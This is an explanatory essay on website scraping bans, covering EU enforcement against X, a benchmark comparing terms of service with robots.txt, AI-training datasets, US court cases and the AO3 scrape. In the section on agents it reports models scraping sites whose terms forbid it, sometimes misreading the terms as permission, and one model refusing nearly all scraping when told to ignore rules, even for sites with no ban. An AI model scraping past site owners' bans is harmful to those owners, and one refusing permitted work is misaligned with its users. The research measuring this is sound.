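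X argued that it would let qualifying researchers scrape if they first obtained a separate agreement, and that indiscriminate scraping would help malicious users and cost it sales of API access. The European Commission replied that X could exempt qualifying researchers in its terms and still bar everyone else. The Commission said that making researchers ask first caused undue delay and exposed those who didn't ask to contract claims for something the law entitled them to do. X pointed out that no researcher had asked for permission to scrape under Article 40(12). The Commission took this as a sign that X's opaque process had discouraged researchers, since the terms mentioned no way for them to apply.

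The Commission also did not accept X's API as a substitute. Researchers who study a recommendation system may need to probe it and watch how it reacts, which they cannot do by requesting posts through an API. X also restricted access to the API. Marsh and Seiling report that X accepted only 4.7% of applications in May 2024. Tech Policy Press' *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* adds that successful applicants could by default collect a million tweets a month, a tenth of what Twitter's academic program had allowed.

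The Commission told X to stop prohibiting qualifying researchers from scraping public data, and gave it until mid-April 2026 to draw up a plan. X may still try to detect and block scrapers that have no right to scrape. Marsh and Seiling therefore expect that a researcher who scrapes without asking may be blocked and have to show X that she qualifies.

The Act makes access depend on who is collecting the data and why, which almost none of the TOS in the 2017 sample did. But it does not protect all research. A study of how people write about losing their jobs would qualify only if it helped to explain a systemic risk in the EU, although the Commission reads "systemic risk" broadly. A researcher who qualifies must still decide whether to quote a post that its author has since deleted.

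The United States has no comparable law. Brown and colleagues describe a 2023 bill that Congress did not pass, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act. It would have let researchers submit proposals to the National Science Foundation, which could have compelled platforms to provide the data.

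## What do scraping bans mean for AI training?

Fiesler and colleagues wrote about researchers and did not discuss generative AI. But companies that train AI systems also scrape, on a much larger scale. The most capable models require copies of billions of web pages, according to *Putting GenAI on Notice* (Atkinson, 2025). A developer can collect these pages with its own crawler or start from Common Crawl, a public archive that has stored hundreds of billions of pages since 2008. Nobody can read the TOS of that many sites by hand, so vague and inconsistent terms cause more trouble for AI developers than for a researcher studying one forum.

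The ethical half of the 2020 study is harder to apply to AI training. Its best examples were discrimination audits, where an important purpose outweighed the ban. Someone training a commercial chatbot would need an equally important purpose.

### Bans that crawlers do not see

In *SCRAPEBENCH*, Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026) compared the TOS and robots.txt files of 1,895 popular websites. They started with the 3,000 most visited sites in Google's Chrome data for February 2026, then removed adult sites, sites mostly not in English, and sites unreachable from the United States. They used GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, to pick out the passages about scraping. When the researchers labeled 15% of the sites themselves, they agreed with the model on 97.9% of the TOS. They counted a robots.txt file as a ban if it shut all bots out of the whole site or named an AI crawler.

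| | No ban in robots.txt | Ban in robots.txt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban in TOS | 269 | 101 | 370 |
| Ban in TOS | 1,024 | 501 | 1,525 |

The terms of service of 80% of the sites prohibit scraping, but two-thirds of those sites have no matching ban in robots.txt. A crawler that checks only robots.txt would treat those 1,024 sites as largely open.

Some of the mismatch is probably due to neglect, but robots.txt also gives site owners limited control. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues explain in *Consent in Crisis* (2024) that site owners can use robots.txt to tell particular crawlers which pages to avoid, while TOS can also restrict how people use the pages afterwards. A site owner who welcomes search engines and objects only to AI training has to know the name of every AI crawler they want to keep out.

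Comparing the 80% with the 54% of social media sites that banned automated collection in 2017 doesn't show that bans have spread. The 2017 sample consisted of social networks, many of them tiny, while Imperial and colleagues sampled popular sites of every kind. They also counted bans in privacy policies and excluded sites that allow scraping on conditions, whereas the earlier study kept them.

Showing a trend requires following the same sites over time, as Longpre and colleagues did for 14,000 web domains behind three open collections of training text, using monthly snapshots from January 2016 to April 2024. In mid-2023, robots.txt files fully blocked at least one major AI developer or web archive from about 1% of the text in those collections. By April 2024 the figure was 5–7%, and among the largest sources it was 20–33%. The increase came just after OpenAI and Google introduced named AI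 crawlers that sites could block. TOS changed more gradually. By 2024 they restricted crawling for 45% of the text in C4, one of the three collections, and clauses that mention generative AI were only starting to become common.

Image collections have the same problem. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) audited CommonPool, a dataset of 12.8 billion captioned pictures, and modeled its reading of TOS partly on the 2020 study. In the English sample it examined, the 50 largest sources supplied about 45% of the pictures, and 60% of those pictures came from sites whose TOS prohibit scraping, which is at least a quarter of the whole sample. CommonPool contains links rather than the pictures themselves, so everyone who uses it has to scrape the pictures again. People had downloaded it more than two million times by July 2025.

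The 60% is weaker evidence of what photographers want, because Lee and colleagues identified each source by the address of the image file, which often belongs to a hosting company or a platform such as Pinterest. In those cases, the ban they recorded is the host's, and the photographer may never have seen it.

### What AI agents do when someone tells them to scrape

Imperial and colleagues also tested whether AI agents obey the bans. They gave six models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Grok 4.20, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3 Max and Kimi K2.5) a tool for fetching pages and told them to scrape each site's landing page. At sites that prohibit scraping, Grok complied with the ban 11% of the time and the other five almost never did. Pasting the site's TOS and robots.txt into the prompt raised compliance above 70% for GPT, Claude and Gemini, but Qwen complied only 2.9% of the time.

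The agents gave a reason for less than half of the violations in a sample. In about 70% of those reasons, the agent disregarded the TOS because robots.txt allowed scraping, which is the mismatch described above. In another 18.5%, the agent misread the TOS as permission. When told to ignore the rules, most agents scraped freely, but Claude refused nearly every request, including 98.5% of those for sites with no ban. Human participants also distinguished poorly between sites with and without a ban. With no mention of legal rules, they decided against scraping 49% of the sites with a ban and 39% of the sites without one.

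These results measure compliance with a site's wording, not with the law. The test counts fetching a single landing page as a violation if the site prohibits scraping, whether or not a court would hold that visitor to the terms. The "right" answer is also the same for a data broker and a student, and Fiesler and colleagues' main complaint about TOS was that they treat such different scrapers alike.

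### Contract or copyright?

An AI company accused of copyright infringement in the United States can claim fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. Courts weigh factors such as the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. Lee and colleagues note that in cases against Anthropic and Meta, the training itself counted as fair use, but the alleged use of pirated copies remained in dispute.

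Fair use is not a defense to a contract claim, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*. In a contract case, the court decides whether the company made a promise and broke it, and people can promise not to do things that copyright law allows. Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996) as the leading precedent for contracts that restrict the use of data more tightly than copyright does. They conclude that a developer could win on copyright and still be liable for breach of contract.

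Defendants usually reply that the contract claim is really a copyright claim. Section 301 of the Copyright Act overrides, or "preempts", a state-law claim if the material is of a kind that copyright covers and the right the plaintiff asserts is equivalent to one that copyright already grants, such as the right to control copying. To avoid preemption, the claim needs an "extra element" that makes it different in kind from an infringement claim.

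In *X Corp. v. Bright Data*, X sued Bright Data for scraping public posts and selling them, contrary to X's terms. Skadden's *District Court Adopts Broad View of Copyright Preemption in Data Scraping Case* (2024) reports that a federal court in California held in 2024 that copyright law preempted the claims over scraping. The ruling makes sense because users, not X, own the copyright in what they post, and a platform that could forbid all copying by contract would have something close to a copyright in other people's writing.

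Reddit's case against Anthropic has gone differently so far. In June 2025 Reddit sued in a California state court, alleging that Anthropic had scraped Reddit users' posts to train its AI chatbot, Claude. Reddit claimed breach of contract, unjust enrichment, trespass to chattels, interference with its contracts with users, and unfair competition, but made no copyright claim. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that it was essentially about copyright. In a filing quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court*, the company wrote that "these mere labels do not and cannot change the gravamen of Reddit's suit". A lawyer interviewed for the article thought Reddit was avoiding copyright claims because they are harder to prove.

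In March 2026 Judge Trina Thompson sent the case back to the state court. She agreed that Reddit's content is the kind of work copyright covers, but found that all five claims had an extra element. The contract claim, for example, rested on "contractual restrictions on the method and purpose of access". According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026), she also relied on terms protecting the site's technical infrastructure. On this reasoning, a clause that forbids bots from burdening a server is more likely to survive than one that only forbids copying.

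Thompson's order decided only which court should hear the case. She wrote that Reddit and Anthropic "are contractually bound" by Reddit's user agreement, but she was working from Reddit's allegations. Anthropic's lawyer called the contract "an allegation of a bargain" at the hearing. Anthropic also had to show that the case belonged in federal court, and any doubt counted in Reddit's favor. Preemption therefore remained open in the state court. Daily Journal's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing* (2026) reports that the companies argued about it for nearly two hours before a San Francisco judge in August 2026.

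Another Reddit case shows how unpredictable the test is. Reddit sued SerpApi, which sells a scraping tool, and Perplexity, an AI search company, alleging that they took Reddit posts from Google's search results by getting around a system that blocks bots. Thompson had ruled that getting around technical safeguards helped make Reddit's unjust enrichment claim different in kind from a copyright claim. The judge in the SerpApi case held that it did not, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), and dismissed the unjust enrichment and unfair competition claims as preempted. Reddit made no contract claim there. The judge let Reddit continue with most of its claims under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, and accepted that a system can control access even if it lets human visitors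 read the same page. A site that blocks bots may therefore gain a federal claim that it would not get from banning scraping in its TOS.

Even if a contract claim survives preemption, the scraping company must have agreed to the contract. That is hard to prove for logged-out scraping, as Meta found when it lost to Bright Data. But a bot that copies a whole website usually copies the TOS page too, so the company that sent it has the ban in its own files. Atkinson argues that this amounts to actual notice and makes the ban enforceable.

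One objection is that a company holding millions of unread contracts has not agreed to any of them in the ordinary sense. That objection is getting weaker now that a language model can find scraping bans with the accuracy Imperial and colleagues reported. But Atkinson says his theory applies equally to scraping for any purpose, so it would also bind a doctoral student whose script happened to save the terms page. He recognizes this danger and would exempt nonprofits that mainly do scientific research.

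### Opting out in the European Union

EU copyright law deals with the question more directly. It permits text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, which can include training AI. As Utsunomiya and colleagues explain, Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive allows such mining if the miner has lawful access and the rights holder has not opted out by machine-readable means. A robots.txt file is an obvious way to opt out. It is less clear whether a sentence in the TOS also counts, because that depends on what machines can read.

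German courts considered this in *Kneschke v. LAION*. LAION, a nonprofit that publishes image datasets, had downloaded a photographer's picture from a stock photo agency whose terms prohibited automated programs. The Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION in 2024 because its copying fell under a separate exception for scientific research, which rights holders cannot opt out of. Utsunomiya and colleagues nevertheless cite the judgment as a warning that developers must respect opt-outs, and the court did suggest in passing that a ban in ordinary language might be machine-readable. In December 2025 the Hamburg appeals court also ruled for LAION, but it took a stricter view of the opt-out, finding that the agency's wording had not been machine-readable by the standards of 2021, when LAION made its copy.

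By that reasoning, the answer could be different for copies made today. GPT-5.2's performance in finding bans is evidence that software can now read them, at least in English, although some agents misread TOS as permission. It is safer for a site to put its objection in both places, but only 501 of the 1,895 sites in *SCRAPEBENCH* did.

### 12.6 million fan works

The Archive of Our Own (AO3) is a nonprofit site for fan fiction, stories that fans write about existing characters and worlds. In 2025 someone scraped 12.6 million works from it and posted them as a dataset on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

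AO3 had no clear rule against the scrape. In *AI and Data Scraping on the Archive*, an announcement from before the scrape, the Organization for Transformative Works explained that the site had no policy against "responsible data collection". Its examples were academic research, Google's search index, and fans saving stories to the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. AO3 did limit how fast pages could be fetched, with no exception for researchers or people building datasets, and since December 2022 it had asked Common Crawl not to crawl it. Whether the scrape broke the policy depends on what "responsible" means.

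Fiesler and colleagues identified four contextual questions that most terms of service don't address, and these are more useful here. The first is what kind of data someone is collecting. Stories on AO3 are creative works, written for other fans and often under pseudonyms. An author who deletes a story from AO3 can't remove it from every copy of a dataset.

Many users who commented on the announcement were angry about AI training. Some wanted developers to ask for consent in advance, which goes further than the right to opt out that the Organization for Transformative Works had supported before the US Copyright Office. The commenters are not a representative sample of AO3's authors, but their comments make it hard to claim that the community welcomed this use.

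Once the dataset is public, there is no fixed answer to who is collecting the data or why. A linguist studying dialogue could download it, and so could a company building a commercial story generator. The linguist would have had a much better case if she had scraped the same works herself, kept them on a secure server and published only word counts, even though the stories and their writers' expectations were the same. Publishing the full texts for unlimited use is hard to defend on any of the four questions, whatever the policy allowed.

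### Blanket bans and purpose tests

If a site bans all scraping, nobody has to trust a scraper's account of its motives, but the ban also stops people the site may have no objection to. By April 2024, robots.txt files barred OpenAI's crawlers from 25.9% of the text in the largest sources of C4, Common Crawl from 13.3%, and the Internet Archive, which runs the Wayback Machine, from 3.2%. Longpre and colleagues warned that such restrictions would hurt academic research and non-commercial AI as well as the companies. The Organization for Transformative Works decided against trying to block all scraping because doing so would also block legitimate uses.

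A test based on purpose would allow the archivist and the linguist to scrape. It would also be stricter than TOS in one respect, because commercial training could be wrong even when a site's terms don't address it. Developers may find that unfair, since the site gave them no warning. They could add that search engines have copied the web for profit for decades with little complaint. That comparison is imperfect because a search engine sends readers to the pages it copied, while a chatbot may make them less likely to visit.

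The bigger difficulty is that data collected for one purpose can be passed on and used for another. LAION could rely on a research exception, but according to Lee and colleagues, early versions of systems including the image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney relied on a LAION dataset. Common Crawl and the Internet Archive likewise collected pages for archiving, and AI developers later used them. A purpose test applied only when data are collected would allow all of this. To work, the test would have to apply again whenever someone reuses the data, and Atkinson's exemption for nonprofit science would need the same condition.

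Platforms have their own reasons for banning scraping. Reddit licenses its users' posts to Google and OpenAI for use in their AI tools, and it argues in its complaint against SerpApi that scraping removes Perplexity's reason to buy a license. It also argues that scrapers defeat its deletion feature, which lets people remove what they wrote about their health or their families, and the judge in that case took this harm seriously. A Reddit user who wants to be able to delete her posts therefore has some reason to support the ban. If she objects to AI training altogether, the ban does little for her, because Reddit can still license her posts to AI companies.
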